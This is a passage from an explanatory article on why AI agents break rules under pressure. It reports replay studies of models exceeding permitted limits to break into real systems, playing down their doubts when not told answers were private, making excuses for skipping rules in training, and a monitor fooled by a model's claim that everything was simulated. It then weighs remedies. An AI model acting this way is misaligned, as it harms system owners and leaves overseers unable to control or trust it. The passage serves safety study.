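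Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with small changes. At one point in the transcript, stronger evidence that the systems were real led Mythos 5 to acknowledge that possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. This counts against the narrowing view, which would suggest that the model merely failed to notice the evidence. But the model did not carry out its original plan when it was told explicitly that it was acting on the public internet.

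A reminder to stay within the assigned task stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the latest thing in the context, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum. This fits the narrowing view and is hard to reconcile with a strong, settled intention to cause damage.

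Mythos 5 did not hide its actions, but it may have played down its doubts. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

For a broader comparison, Anthropic built simulated versions of these tests in which the only solution required going beyond the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. The models also took such actions only when they described the situation as at least partly fake, and this time they were right.

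Before the incidents, Mythos 5 had already made milder excuses in about 2 to 3 percent of its training episodes, for example by deciding that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed a rule. The mask account predicts that conduct under pressure will match earlier signs of a motive, and here it did. But the motive that best fits the evidence is to finish the task, which is what developers train models to do.

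### Choosing a remedy

Developers have to prevent damage whether a model is malicious, reckless or playing a part, and some precautions work in all three cases. One is cutting test environments off from the internet. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if this had been done as intended.

However, even automated monitoring depends partly on the diagnosis. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it also accepted the claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. A developer who thinks a model is honestly confused will want the monitor to read the model's reasoning, while one who suspects biased reasoning should also judge the actions without it.

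Other remedies work only if they address the actual cause.

| Remedy | When it should help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **A way to quit without penalty** | The model sees no acceptable way to stop | An internal Anthropic model quit in every replay soon after losing its target, and in 40% at a later point |
| **A notice that access is forbidden** | The model assumes it has permission | Claude Opus 4.7's actions against the real target fell from 69% to 23% |
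| **A request to check the plan for violations** | The model has overlooked a rule | GPT-4o followed 53% of rules under high pressure, compared with 55% without the request |
| **Training on impossible tasks** | The model has learned to finish at any cost | Average biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 |

The internal model quit when offered the chance, which is evidence that it didn't want to do damage, since a model that did would have had no reason to quit. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times. A working way to quit might have prevented these two models' break-ins.

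The training in the last row rewarded models for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic had early versions of this training when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model, partly because weak evidence suggested they made models lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. The diagnosis matters in decisions like this because persistence is useful in most work, and developers are reluctant to train it away unless they think it causes harm.

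If desperation contributes to misconduct, developers could also watch for it in a model's activations. Anthropic suggests this as an early warning, but cautions against training models to suppress emotional language because that could teach them to hide the underlying state. Jiang and Tang instead kept urgent messages and failing tools away from the part of an agent that makes plans. This reduced the drop in rule-following from 22 to 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o.

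A remedy that helps one model may not help another. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports an experiment that gave agents a stored identity, including memories of resisting pressure. The stored identity improved the results of Google's Gemma by 10 percentage points when someone argued that a rule didn't apply. It had no reliable effect on GLM or DeepSeek.

These remedies would be inadequate for a model whose goal was to do harm, because it could accept failure during training and wait for a better opportunity. PropensityBench can't identify such a model, since the harmful tool was always the only one that worked. Developers could repeat the test with a safe tool that also works. If a model under pressure still chose the harmful one, a drive to finish the task would not explain its choice.
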